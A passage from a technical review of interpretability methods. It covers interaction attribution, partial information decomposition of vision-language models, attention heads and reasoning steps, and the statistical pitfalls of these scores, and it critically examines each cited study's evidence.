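A deletion test removes patches one after another, starting with those a method ranks as most important, and records how quickly the model's prediction falls. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. In the pointing game, a method succeeds if its highest-ranked spot lies inside the marked box.

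| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | 0.269 | 0.286 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.335 |
| Random map | 0.309 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradients | 0.315 | 0.433 |
| GradCAM | 0.332 | 0.268 |

The paper emphasizes its improvement over GradCAM, a widely used method that highlights the image regions behind a classification. The deletion score falls from 0.332 to 0.269, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁸. However, GradCAM is a weak baseline because it does worse than a random map on this test. The improvement is 0.025 over Integrated Gradients, the best of the other methods, and 0.040 over a random map.

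Stochastic Hi-Fi has an advantage on the deletion test because it computes its scores by removing patches and measuring the effect. On the pointing game, it scores about the same as GradCAM, while plain gradients hit the marked box much more often. Aghilar and colleagues describe their localisation results as mixed and say the coarse grid limits them. Neither test shows whether the patches labelled redundant or synergistic really are, because both use only a ranking of patches by importance.

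### Attention heads in GPT-2

The same procedure applies to a model's internal components. Aghilar and colleagues used it on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, which move information from one token to another. The task was to complete sentences like "After Anna and Ben had lunch, Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads involved and their roles. Duplicate-token and induction heads help detect that Ben appears twice. S-inhibition heads pass this information on, so that the name-mover heads copy "Anna" to the end of the sentence.

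Aghilar and colleagues chose ten of these heads as inputs. They replaced the output of each absent head with its average on sentences without a repeated name, rather than with a background sample. The loss was the model's score for the wrong name minus its score for the right one, so the results are in the same units as those scores. With ten heads, they could run all 1,024 coalitions, using 30 prompts for each of five random seeds.

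| Head | Role | Stand-alone gain | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |

The main finding is that testing one head at a time misses heads that matter in combination. Heads 9.9 and 4.11 have almost no effect alone but improve the model's answer by 0.534 and 0.441 in their best contexts. This makes sense for a name mover, which needs information from other heads to copy the right name. Head 10.0, which Aghilar and colleagues also call nearly invisible, is a weaker example because its stand-alone gain, though negative, is larger in size than that of one of the S-inhibition heads.

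The stand-alone gain measures the effect of restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated. Researchers often do the reverse and ablate one head in an otherwise intact model. The experiment shows that restoring heads one at a time misses these heads, but ablating them one at a time could still find them, since a name mover's partners are then all intact. MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that takes little compute and can be done before running every coalition. The analyst ablates a group of heads together and compares the change with the sum of the changes from ablating each alone. A difference proves that some heads in the group interact, though not which ones. If there is no difference, the interactions may be absent or may cancel.

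Aghilar and colleagues predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, because they can replace each other, and that heads with different roles would be mainly synergistic. They report that both predictions held. The table gives average pair synergy and redundancy for some of the groups, and includes a second analysis that used 26 heads.

| Pairs of heads | Synergy and redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy and redundancy, 26 heads |
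|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272, 0.165 | 0.203, 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200, 0.039 | 0.148, 0.158 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383, 0.003 | 0.475, 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000, 0.226 | 0.198, 0.244 |

With ten heads, both groups of same-role heads have more synergy than redundancy, contrary to the prediction. The paper describes the S-inhibition heads as mildly synergistic in one place and as evidence of substitution in another. With 26 heads, redundancy exceeds synergy in both groups, but only by 0.033 and 0.010. The strongest redundancy among the ten heads is between two heads that have different roles but both help detect the repeated name. The synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads is the most convincing result, because it is large in both analyses and fits the known order in which these heads pass on information.

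The two analyses also show how much a head's scores depend on which other heads count as inputs. From the ten-head analysis to the larger set, the stand-alone gain of head 8.6 falls from 0.467 to 0.017, and the synergistic score of head 9.9 rises from 0.586 to 2.560. In the ten-head analysis, the other 16 heads were always present and could support the head under study.

Head 9.6 has the most negative unique score among the ten, −1.214, and this score hardly varies between seeds. In at least one context, restoring the head makes the answer worse by that amount. Aghilar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that 9.6 is a backup head, which takes over only when the main name movers fail. Their own table of 26 heads weakens this reading, because it lists 9.6 as an ordinary name mover, and the six heads it lists as backups all have less negative scores, between −0.084 and −0.538. Head 9.6 may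 instead copy the wrong name when the S-inhibition heads are missing. Knowing which context gives the smallest gain would help decide between these explanations.

A negative unique score also changes the meaning of the redundant score, because redundancy is the stand-alone gain minus the unique score. Head 9.6 has a redundancy of 1.368, although it never improves the answer by more than 0.191. At most 0.153 of that redundancy, the head's stand-alone gain, can mean that other heads do the same job, and the remaining 1.215 is harm. An analyst should report these two parts separately whenever a unique score is below zero.

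### Integrated Hessians and Archipelago

Two older methods also test for interactions in a trained model but need far fewer model runs than testing every coalition. Both compare the case x with a fixed baseline x′, such as a black image or a sentence of blanks.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves all the inputs gradually from the baseline to their actual values and adds up how sensitive the output is to each input along the way. Integrated Hessians applies this procedure to its own result, to find how much input j contributes to the contribution of input i:

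Γij = (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xi∂xj dα dβ,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. An input's score with itself, Γii, has an extra term and represents its main effect. All the scores together add up to f(x) − f(x′).

In one example, a pretrained language model correctly classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive, and Integrated Hessians measured a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller network trained from scratch classified the sentence as negative, and the interactions between its words were mostly negative.

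The method does not fully separate interactions from main effects. If f is the product of two inputs, the baseline is 0 and both inputs are 1, then Γ11, Γ12, Γ21 and Γ22 are all 1/4, so half of a pure interaction appears as main effects. A product of three inputs is spread evenly over nine scores, which don't show that all three inputs are necessary. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) extended the method to triples in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*. They trained a model on 500 samples from a formula that contains two three-way products, and the triple scores recovered both. The method also requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in networks built from piecewise linear functions, so Janizek and colleagues had to adapt it for them.

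*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, a method that needs no derivatives. It tests each pair of inputs with the same difference of four outputs as the Shapley indices, but only twice, once with all other inputs at their actual values and once with them at the baseline. The number of model runs therefore grows with the square of the number of inputs. Archipelago averages the squares of the two differences for each pair, then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. A group's score is the change in output when its inputs move from the baseline to their actual values and all other inputs stay at the baseline.

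On three-input exclusive-or, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, Archipelago finds an interaction in every pair. The difference is +2 when the third input is 1 and −2 when it is 0, and squaring prevents these values from cancelling. Archipelago then merges the pairs into one group of three with a score of 1, which is correct. The pairs are informative here because the method fixes the third input instead of averaging over it. But merging hides structure, since x1·x2 + x2·x3 gives the same group of three without any three-way interaction. Janizek and colleagues point out that the group score measures the group's total contribution, not how much its members interact.

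Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested these methods on networks whose learned rule they could be fairly sure of. They trained small networks to perfect accuracy on strings that are valid only if the first two symbols are identical. A good method should rank the interaction between those two symbols above all others. A method that always does so scores 1, and random rankings score about 0.5.

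| Method | Baseline of zeros | Baselines drawn from valid strings | Baselines drawn from invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Interaction Index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Integrated Hessians and Archipelago each went from perfect to worse than random when only the source of the baselines changed. On a harder language of nested brackets, Archipelago scored at most 0.554 and Integrated Hessians at most 0.837. The two Shapley indices scored about 0.99 when the replacement values came from the conditional distribution given the remaining symbols, and about 0.88 to 0.95 with various interventional backgrounds. The indices that Aghilar and colleagues criticise can therefore find pairwise rules reliably, given a suitable background. But they become impractical for long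 inputs because calculating them exactly requires every coalition, as it does for Stochastic Hi-Fi.

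## Applying the measures to large neural networks

Testing every coalition is impractical for a model with thousands of attention heads or a text with thousands of tokens. Researchers who apply PID to such models usually group the variables into two sources and one target. The table shows the sources and targets they chose in three applications.

| Application | The two sources | Target | PID measure | Estimator | Intervention |
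|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models | The image and the text | The model's answer | BROJA | BATCH | Removing the image |
| Attention heads | The activity of two heads at one token | Their activity at the next token | I_min or MMI (accounts differ) | Published software for time series | Ablation, noise and retraining |
| Reasoning steps | The earlier steps and the current step | The final answer | BROJA | CVX on clustered text | Training on selected texts |

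Only the first application uses the model's inputs as sources. The other two measure relationships inside the network or within the text it writes, so they do not directly show which inputs the model relies on.

### Text, images and sound

Liang and colleagues, who developed CVX and BATCH, used PID in 2023 to study datasets and models that combine text, images and sound. The sources are two kinds of input. The target is the true label when studying a dataset, or the model's prediction when studying a model. They also used the dataset results to choose models, including for problems in pathology, mood prediction and robotics.

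BATCH trains one classifier on each source, then searches for the joint distribution that is consistent with both classifiers and has the most redundancy. The method takes only two sources, so an analyst studying a video with words, pictures and sound has to study the sources in pairs or merge two of them.

Because the method doesn't intervene on the model, it can attribute information to an input the model ignores. If a model ignores the picture and answers "yellow" to questions about the colour of bananas and "red" to those about tomatoes, PID still measures redundant information in the question and the picture.

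The result also depends on how the analyst divides the input. Liang and colleagues drew points from two overlapping clusters and used the cluster as the label. The decomposition changed when they described each point by its distance and angle instead of its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Text and image are a natural pair of sources, but there is often no obvious way to divide the components inside a network.

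### Twenty-six vision-language models

A large vision-language model takes an image and a text and writes a reply. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied BATCH to 26 such models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. The target was each model's own answer to multiple-choice questions from four datasets. BATCH was trained on 1,500 to 3,246 questions per dataset, and the PID values come from another 500 to 1,083.

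To measure what a model does with the image alone, they replaced the embeddings of the text (the vectors that represent its tokens) with random noise of the same average and spread. To measure what it does with the text alone, they replaced the image's embeddings instead. This solves the banana problem, because a model that ignores the picture gives the same answers when noise replaces it, so all the information counts as unique to the text.

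However, BROJA assumes that the three sets of probabilities come from one joint distribution, and with masking they do not. In an ordinary PID, the probability of an answer given only the text is an average over the real images that occur with that text. Here it is the model's output when noise replaces the image, which may be unlike its output for any real image. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their values hold only for this way of masking an input.

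There was little redundant information and little information unique to the image. The question format makes this result likely. Suppose each picture shows a cat or a dog, and the options are either "A: cat, B: dog" or the reverse, with all four combinations equally common. A model that recognises the animal always picks the right letter, but neither the picture nor the text alone predicts that letter. This is exclusive-or, with 1 bit of synergy. If the model ignores the picture and always chooses "cat", the letter depends only on the text, which then has 1 bit of unique information. High synergy therefore shows that the model used the picture, but simple recognition is enough to produce high synergy.

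When the image alone gives almost no information, all non-negative PIDs nearly agree, so the choice of BROJA matters little. Synergy is then close to the information the image adds once the text is known. Interaction information, which needs no PID definition, tracks accuracy about as well. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models, with the sign of interaction information changed to match the convention used here.

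| Dataset | Accuracy and synergy | Accuracy and text-unique information | Accuracy and interaction information | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general visual reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| POPE (hallucination) | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot (hallucination) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA (medical knowledge) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

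The last column reports an intervention in which Xiu and colleagues removed the image and measured how far accuracy fell. Models with more synergy lost more accuracy. Some agreement between synergy and the accuracy drop is inevitable, because the synergy score also compares a model's answers with and without a usable image. Still, the result supports interpreting synergy as reliance on the image, most clearly for MMBench and POPE.

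Xiu and colleagues call MMBench and POPE "synergy-driven". They call the other two datasets, where models use less synergy and more text-unique information, "knowledge-driven". That name suits the medical questions better than Reefknot, whose questions here come from a subset about perception. Models may also rely on the wording when they fail to interpret the picture, which would raise text-unique information without requiring special knowledge. They conclude that text-unique information predicts accuracy better in the knowledge-driven group. This is true relative to the synergy-driven group, but synergy still has a slightly higher correlation with accuracy on both knowledge-driven datasets. Many of the 26 models also come from the same families, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

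InternVL and Qwen models consistently used more synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian models used more text-unique information. On the synergy-driven datasets, larger models used more synergy than smaller ones from the same family in nine of ten comparisons, and more text-unique information in four. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* describes a similar split between tasks, with models showing high synergy on tasks that require reasoning about images and relying more on text for tasks that require expert knowledge.

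Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens to find where synergy arises in the network. This method applies the model's final output step to the internal state after each layer. Text-unique information generally grew through the layers, then dropped at the last layer, where synergy rose sharply. But the lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for two of the six models, and a third did not show the final drop. Some of the change at the last layer may come from the lens, because training fits the output step only to the last layer's state.

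The researchers also retrained two sizes of the model LLaVA-1.5 and measured synergy and text-unique information during training. Synergy stayed low in the first stage, which only adapted image embeddings to the language model, and rose in the second, when the models learned to follow instructions about images. Text-unique information also stayed low and then rose, although the language model could already process text before this training. The models may therefore have been learning to answer in the required format as well as to combine image and text.

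### Synergy between attention heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, look for synergy between a language model's components. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model one of 60 prompts, such as a sentence to correct or a story to write, and let it generate 100 tokens.
2. At each token, record the length of every attention head's output vector. This gives one series of 100 numbers per head.
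3. For each pair of heads, decompose the information that their values at one token give about their values at the next.
4. Average the results over prompts and over each head's partners. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the redundancy rank from the synergy rank.

The third step uses integrated information decomposition, an extension of PID that also splits the target into parts. It sorts information by which of PID's four forms it takes at each of the two times, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. The study's "synergy" is information that only the two heads together provide at both times. Suppose two heads are each strong or weak at random, but whether they match never changes. Neither head predicts anything alone, but together they predict whether their next values will match. The study's "redundancy" is information that both heads contain at both times, as when two heads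 rise and fall together over several tokens.

In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers the most redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern for its experts, subnetworks that the model switches on only for some tokens. Pythia-1B, which has saved copies from different stages of training, lacked the pattern at first and developed it gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this with the human brain, where earlier work found redundancy in sensory and motor areas and synergy in the areas between them.

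The study reports using the PID measure I_min for these results, but Riedl and Rosas (2026) say in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that it used MMI. Rosas is an author of both papers. Both measures count a two-bit copy as partly synergistic, which can distort the ranking of heads. Suppose two unconnected heads each hold a fair bit and keep repeating it. One would expect each head to have 1 bit of unique information, but calculating the 16 atoms with MMI gives 2 bits of lasting synergy and no lasting redundancy, while the remaining positive and negative atoms cancel. A head can therefore rank as highly synergistic because its activity is steady and unrelated to that of other heads. The middle layers may contain heads that combine information, heads that work separately, or both.

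The study's interventions show that the ranking is still useful. Switching heads off in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding it to random heads. Adding it to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least.

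These results fit the claim that synergistic heads integrate information, but heads that work separately would also be hard to replace. The synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers, while the random control heads came from the whole network, so their position may explain part of the difference. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers would test this.

In the training experiments, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues updated only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. With reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model generates itself, training the synergistic half gave higher MATH accuracy than training a random half or the redundant half. The differences were about 1.4 and 5.0 times the standard deviation between runs, respectively. With five runs per group,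 the smaller difference is only just significant at the 5% level. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helps a model generalise while supervised training leads it to memorise, but evidence from one small model isn't enough to establish this.

None of these results shows which inputs a model relies on, because the sources and the target are both head activity and neither includes the prompt. Two heads could be synergistic while the model ignored half of the prompt. The length of a head's output also leaves out its direction, which carries much of the content. In the GPT-2 experiment in the previous section, a name-mover head that copied "Ben" instead of "Anna" could produce an output of the same length. That experiment measured how heads affect an answer, which is closer to what a user wants to know. To study inputs, an analyst would have to vary parts of the prompt and use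 the model's output as the target.

### Repetition in reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often repeat themselves. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, introduce SLIDER to detect this. For each step, the sources are the current step and the text of all earlier steps, and the target is the final answer. The repetition index of a step is

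redundant information − η × max(information unique to the current step, synergy),

where η is at least 1. A positive index marks the step as repetitive.

A single reasoning text is only one sample, so SLIDER has to create more:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the problem and the reasoning up to 50 times, changing the numbers but keeping the steps.
2. A small language model converts the current step, the earlier steps and the answer of each version into embeddings.
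3. A clustering algorithm sorts each of the three sets of embeddings into ten groups, and each group counts as one value.
4. CVX computes the BROJA decomposition from the frequencies of these values.

The samples come from GPT-4o-mini's rewriting, not from the model under study. They show how the numbers in a fixed text vary together, but not what the model under study would have written for other numbers.

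In one example, James runs x miles a day, five days a week, at 10 miles an hour, and the question is how many hours he runs each week. The reasoning model QwQ-32B finds the answer in step 4, checks it another way in step 5 and confirms it in step 6. Halder and colleagues report the atoms for 10, 15 and 20 clusters. With their η of 1.25, these give the following index values:

| Step | 10 clusters | 15 clusters | 20 clusters |
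|---|---|---|---|
| 4: computes the answer | −0.53 | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| 5: checks it another way | +0.15 | +0.13 | −0.01 |
| 6: confirms it | +0.17 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

With ten clusters, the index agrees with how a reader would judge the steps. Halder and colleagues conclude that the pattern is stable because redundancy remains the largest atom in steps 5 and 6. But with 20 clusters, step 5 no longer counts as repetitive.

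Discretising the embeddings raises a deeper problem. In this example, only x varies, and the answer is always x/2. Step 1 states x, which determines the answer, so no later step adds any information about it. With exact texts, the unique information and synergy of every later step would be zero, and the index would be positive even for step 4, which does the necessary calculation. Step 4 seems new only because the embeddings and clusters have lost information contained in the earlier steps. Halder and colleagues prove that a step which repeats relevant earlier content has a positive index, but a step with a positive index does not necessarily repeat anything.

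In this example, the loss is large. The answer has almost 10 bits of entropy because x can take 991 values, but ten clusters can preserve at most 3.3 bits. The embedding model may also group sentences by wording instead of by the size of their numbers. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on the embedding model and the clustering.

Small samples add another error. The example used 1,000 versions of the problem, but the larger experiments used at most 50 per problem, for a table with 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells. If the three sets of clusters were unrelated and the clusters in each set were equally common, estimates from 50 samples would average about 2.8 bits for the joint information and 1.2 bits for each source alone. By the rule of thumb in the section on estimation, a table this size needs more than 4,000 samples.

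Halder and colleagues tested the index on PRMBench, a dataset in which annotators marked redundant steps. It classified 61.91% of steps correctly, compared with 51.60% for the similarity between embeddings and 48.38% for a measure of how much each step reduces uncertainty about the next token. The index beat the better baseline by over 10 points, but both baselines did about as well as a coin toss. The paper does not report what share of steps are redundant. If most are not, a rule that never marks a step as redundant could do better than 61.91%.

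### Repetition and length

SLIDER scores a whole reasoning text by counting the steps with a positive index. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between this count and text length was 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Halder and colleagues take this as evidence that more repetitive texts are longer.

Part of this correlation is automatic, because a text with more steps has more chances to contain a positive index. The researchers also sorted the 1,000 texts into 50 groups by length and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual texts. Suppose the number of steps rises evenly from three to ten with length, and 30% of steps after the first are marked as repetitive at random. The averages of groups of 20 texts would still have a correlation with length of about 0.9, compared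 with only about 0.5 for individual texts.

It is unclear how far this applies to the real data. SLIDER divides texts with more than ten paragraphs into at most ten steps, which limits the effect for long texts. Using the share of repetitive steps instead of their number, or comparing texts with the same number of steps, would help check this, but the paper does neither. On AIME2025, a set of harder problems, the correlations were 0.75, 0.89 and 0.82 for the same models in the same order. These come from only seven groups, so 0.75 is just short of significance at the 5% level.

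Halder and colleagues came closest to an intervention with a training experiment. For each of 1,000 problems, they had one solution from QwQ-32B and one from the DeepSeek model. They built nine training sets that differed in how often they used the more repetitive solution, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. Models trained on less repetitive sets gave shorter answers (the rank correlation between repetition and length was 0.98), while accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 89.5%.

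This shows that the count can help select training data, but the paper does not compare it with choosing the shorter of the two solutions, which might have worked just as well. A more direct test of the index would be to delete a step it marks as repetitive, let the model continue from there, and check whether the answer changes.

### Information decomposition as a test for emergence

Researchers often call an ability "emergent" when a system has it but its parts do not. Riedl and Rosas propose using the same criterion for attention heads, groups of AI agents and people working with AI. Under it, behaviour is emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Anyone claiming emergence would have to name the parts, the target, the time interval and the redundancy measure.

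This would make such claims easier to dispute. For example, Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after a model has memorised its training data, is a shift from redundancy to synergy. They predict that the O-information of the model's internal state will change from positive to negative during the improvement, and say that a smooth drift would count against the conjecture. They also advise checking estimates against shuffled data and avoiding causal claims without an intervention.

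As a definition of emergence, however, the criterion is too easy to meet. The bank's AND rule has at least 0.189 bits of synergy under any non-negative PID, but few people would call a loan rule with two conditions emergent. Riedl and Rosas write "only if", which makes synergy necessary but not sufficient, yet in their examples they treat positive synergy as sufficient.

Their tests can also give positive results when the agents don't interact. One test uses the current states of two agents as the sources and the pair's next state as the target. If the agents never communicate and each keeps repeating its own random bit, this is the two-bit copy again. The synergy is 1 bit under MMI and I_min, and zero under BROJA.

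Another test uses a variable V that describes the whole group, such as the sum of the agents' numbers. It computes

I(V now; V next) − Σ I(agent k now; V next),

and counts a positive result as a sign of emergence. For the same two agents, the sum predicts itself with 1.5 bits and each agent predicts it with 0.5 bits, so the score is +0.5. The synergy here comes from adding the numbers and not from anything the agents do together.

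These cases matter for one of the paper's main examples, an earlier experiment by Riedl. Ten language-model agents each proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Both tests gave positive results. The experiment checked them with MMI and I_min, which give the same result on the two-bit copy, although Riedl and Rosas recommend a second measure that is "able to disagree with the first". It also included a control for agents' tendency to repeat themselves, so the finding does not rest on the two scores alone. Asking the agents to think about what the others might do made the group's behaviour much more stable. The experiment assigned these instructions at random, so this is better evidence that the agents' behaviour depended on the instructions than a positive synergy score would be.

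The argument about people working with AI has a different weakness. Riedl and Rosas infer synergy partly from people giving better answers with an AI's help, even to questions the AI could not solve alone. But better performance alone does not establish synergistic information. A quiet room may also improve people's answers, but if it is equally quiet every time, it carries no information about which answers are right. The study they draw on also estimated a PID directly and found positive synergy, which is more relevant to their criterion.

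The proposal works better as a reporting standard than as a definition of emergence. Requiring positive interaction information in the test on pairs of agents would avoid the dependence on a PID measure. The two agents that never communicate would then correctly fail, with a value of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. For the test on the group's sum, a researcher could form artificial groups from agents that played in different games under the same conditions. These agents cannot have influenced each other, so only a score above theirs would be evidence of interaction.

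## Checking what a score says about how the model computes

An analyst can still draw the wrong conclusion about how a model works after naming the target, collecting enough samples, passing a permutation test and breaking the correlations that make unused inputs look informative. Information measures depend only on a table of probabilities, which combines the model's rule with the frequencies of its inputs. They treat output values only as labels, leave out the steps between input and output, and give rare cases little weight.

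### Input frequencies

Suppose a model outputs the exclusive-or of two independent bits, X1 and X2. X1 is fair, and the first column of the table lists the probability that X2 equals 1.

| Frequency of X2 = 1 | I(X1;output) | I(X2;output) | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 0 | 0.081 |

When X2 is 0, the output equals X1, so X1 alone predicts the output better as X2 = 1 becomes rarer. Synergy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 and then to 0.081, although the function is the same in every row. All non-negative PIDs give these same values because X2 alone gives no information about the output. Changing X2 always reverses the output, but someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the model copies X1 and hardly uses X2.

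Measures that use variance instead of information have the same problem. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) studies a method that splits a model's output into its average, the effects of single inputs, and an interaction that the single inputs cannot explain. For exclusive-or with two fair bits, the interaction accounts for all of the output's variance. If one of the bits equals 1 only 10% of the time, the interaction accounts for 36%. Similarly, *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that the product of two inputs is a pure interaction only if they are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero. If two independent inputs have a variance of 1 and a mean of 3, the interaction accounts for only about 5% of the variance of their product.

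Correlation between the inputs also changes the scores of a fixed rule, as in the earlier example of the bank's AND rule. To check for both problems, the analyst can recompute the scores at several input frequencies and change one input at a time in individual cases. Flipping X2 always changes the exclusive-or, however rare X2 = 1 is in the data. Ablation is less direct because its result depends on the background distribution, from which the replacement values are drawn. Replacing X2 with a fair bit changes the output half the time, but replacing it with a bit that equals 1 only 10% of the time, as in the data, changes the output 18% of the time.

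### Direction and size

Mutual information ignores the direction of an effect, as the earlier example of a bank that reverses every decision showed, and also its size. Suppose two models predict house prices only from whether a house has a garden, and half the houses have one. One model adds $100 for a garden and the other subtracts $100,000. In both models, knowing whether a house has a garden gives exactly 1 bit of information about its predicted price.

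Pérez-Reche (2026) notes in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* that mutual information, total correlation and O-information do not change under an invertible transformation of a single variable. This is convenient when the units are arbitrary, but it also means that these scores do not show the direction or size of an input's effect.

The check is to report signed effects next to the information scores, as the table does for four rules with independent fair inputs. NOT-AND is the rule used by the bank that reverses every AND decision. X2 has the same effect as X1 in every row, and the interaction has the opposite sign when the inputs differ.

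| Rule | Average output | Effect of changing X1 from 0 to 1 | Interaction when the inputs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| OR | 0.75 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| NOT-AND | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The first three rules have the same information scores but different signed effects. The interaction column shows that, surprisingly, AND and OR contain the same interaction as exclusive-or at half the size, and differ from each other only in the sign of that interaction and in their average output.

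Signed effects need a stated distribution too. Lengerich and colleagues point out that an analyst can write AND either as a bonus of 1 when both inputs are 1, with no separate effects, or as the combination in the table. Both versions give the same outputs but suggest different explanations. Their method removes this freedom by requiring the interaction to average zero for each value of either input. When they applied it to models trained on real data, some of the corrected effects contradicted the original ones.

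### Internal steps

Exclusive-or also shows why a score that depends only on inputs and outputs cannot reveal the steps of a calculation. One network computes "X1 OR X2" and "X1 AND X2" in two hidden units, and outputs 1 when only the OR unit is on. Another computes "X1 but not X2" and "X2 but not X1", and outputs 1 when either unit is on. The networks give the same output for every input, so any such score is the same for both, whatever the input distribution.

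Measuring the hidden units does not help in this example. With fair inputs, each hidden unit gives 0.311 bits about the output in both networks, the two units together give 1 bit, and the interaction is +0.377. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 for the OR unit and for the output makes the networks' probability tables identical. Any PID that is unaffected by relabelling must therefore give both networks the same atoms.

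Ablation does distinguish the two networks. In one, setting the OR unit to 0 changes the output for half of all inputs, and setting the AND unit to 0 changes it for a quarter. In the other, setting either unit to 0 changes the output for a quarter of inputs.

The same limitation affects mechanistic redundancy, a term that *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) introduced. Liardi and colleagues argue that a measure cannot isolate this redundancy if relabelling does not change its value, because different mechanisms can produce the same distribution up to a change of labels. For example, one model could output two independent bits unchanged, while another outputs the first bit and the exclusive-or of both. The models' four possible outputs correspond one to one, so such a measure gives both the same redundancy, although only the second model combines its inputs.

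Even full access to a network may not reveal which steps it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 subnetworks that compute the function perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each one's neurons as logic gates. They also tried to match two candidate formulas to the neurons, and tested each match by changing intermediate values in the formula and the network together. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

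These counts come from very small networks, and training on up to four tasks at once lowered the counts. The researchers had every weight, so the calculation itself could be known, but they had no criterion for choosing among simplified descriptions of it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the network does and how it responds to changes. By that standard, an analyst should state which intervention's effects the explanation predicts, and should not present one successful match as the only possible account.

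### Rare cases

Suppose a bank approves everyone with a clean credit record except applicants with a fraud flag, which one applicant in 1,000 has, independently of their record. On average, the flag provides 0.001 bits of information about the decision, or 0.006 bits to someone who already knows the record. An analyst would probably drop the flag as irrelevant, even though the bank rejects every applicant who has it, whatever their record.

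Pointwise information measures what an input value gives about the output in a single case:

i(x;y) = log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ].

The average of the pointwise value over all cases is the mutual information. The pointwise value can also be calculated given the other inputs. For an applicant with a clean record, the probability of refusal is 1 in 1,000, and the flag raises it to 1. The pointwise value is then log₂ 1000 = 9.97 bits, so anyone reading a list of the highest values would notice the flag at once.

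Pointwise values, like those of the shared-exclusions measure, are negative when an input makes the actual output less likely. Riedl and Rosas cite other decompositions, by Robin Ince and by Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier, that extend the pointwise approach to redundancy and synergy.

The remedy is only partial. A pointwise value describes only cases that occur, and 37% of random samples of 1,000 applicants would include no one with the flag. A high value also partly reflects rarity. If only one applicant in a million had the flag, its value would double to 19.9 bits, but its effect on the decision would be the same. An input the model doesn't use can also score highly if it is correlated with one that the model uses.

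A better check is to insert values that are rare in the data into ordinary cases. Setting the fraud flag for every applicant turns every approval into a refusal, which no average over the original data would show.

### Statistical patterns and mechanisms

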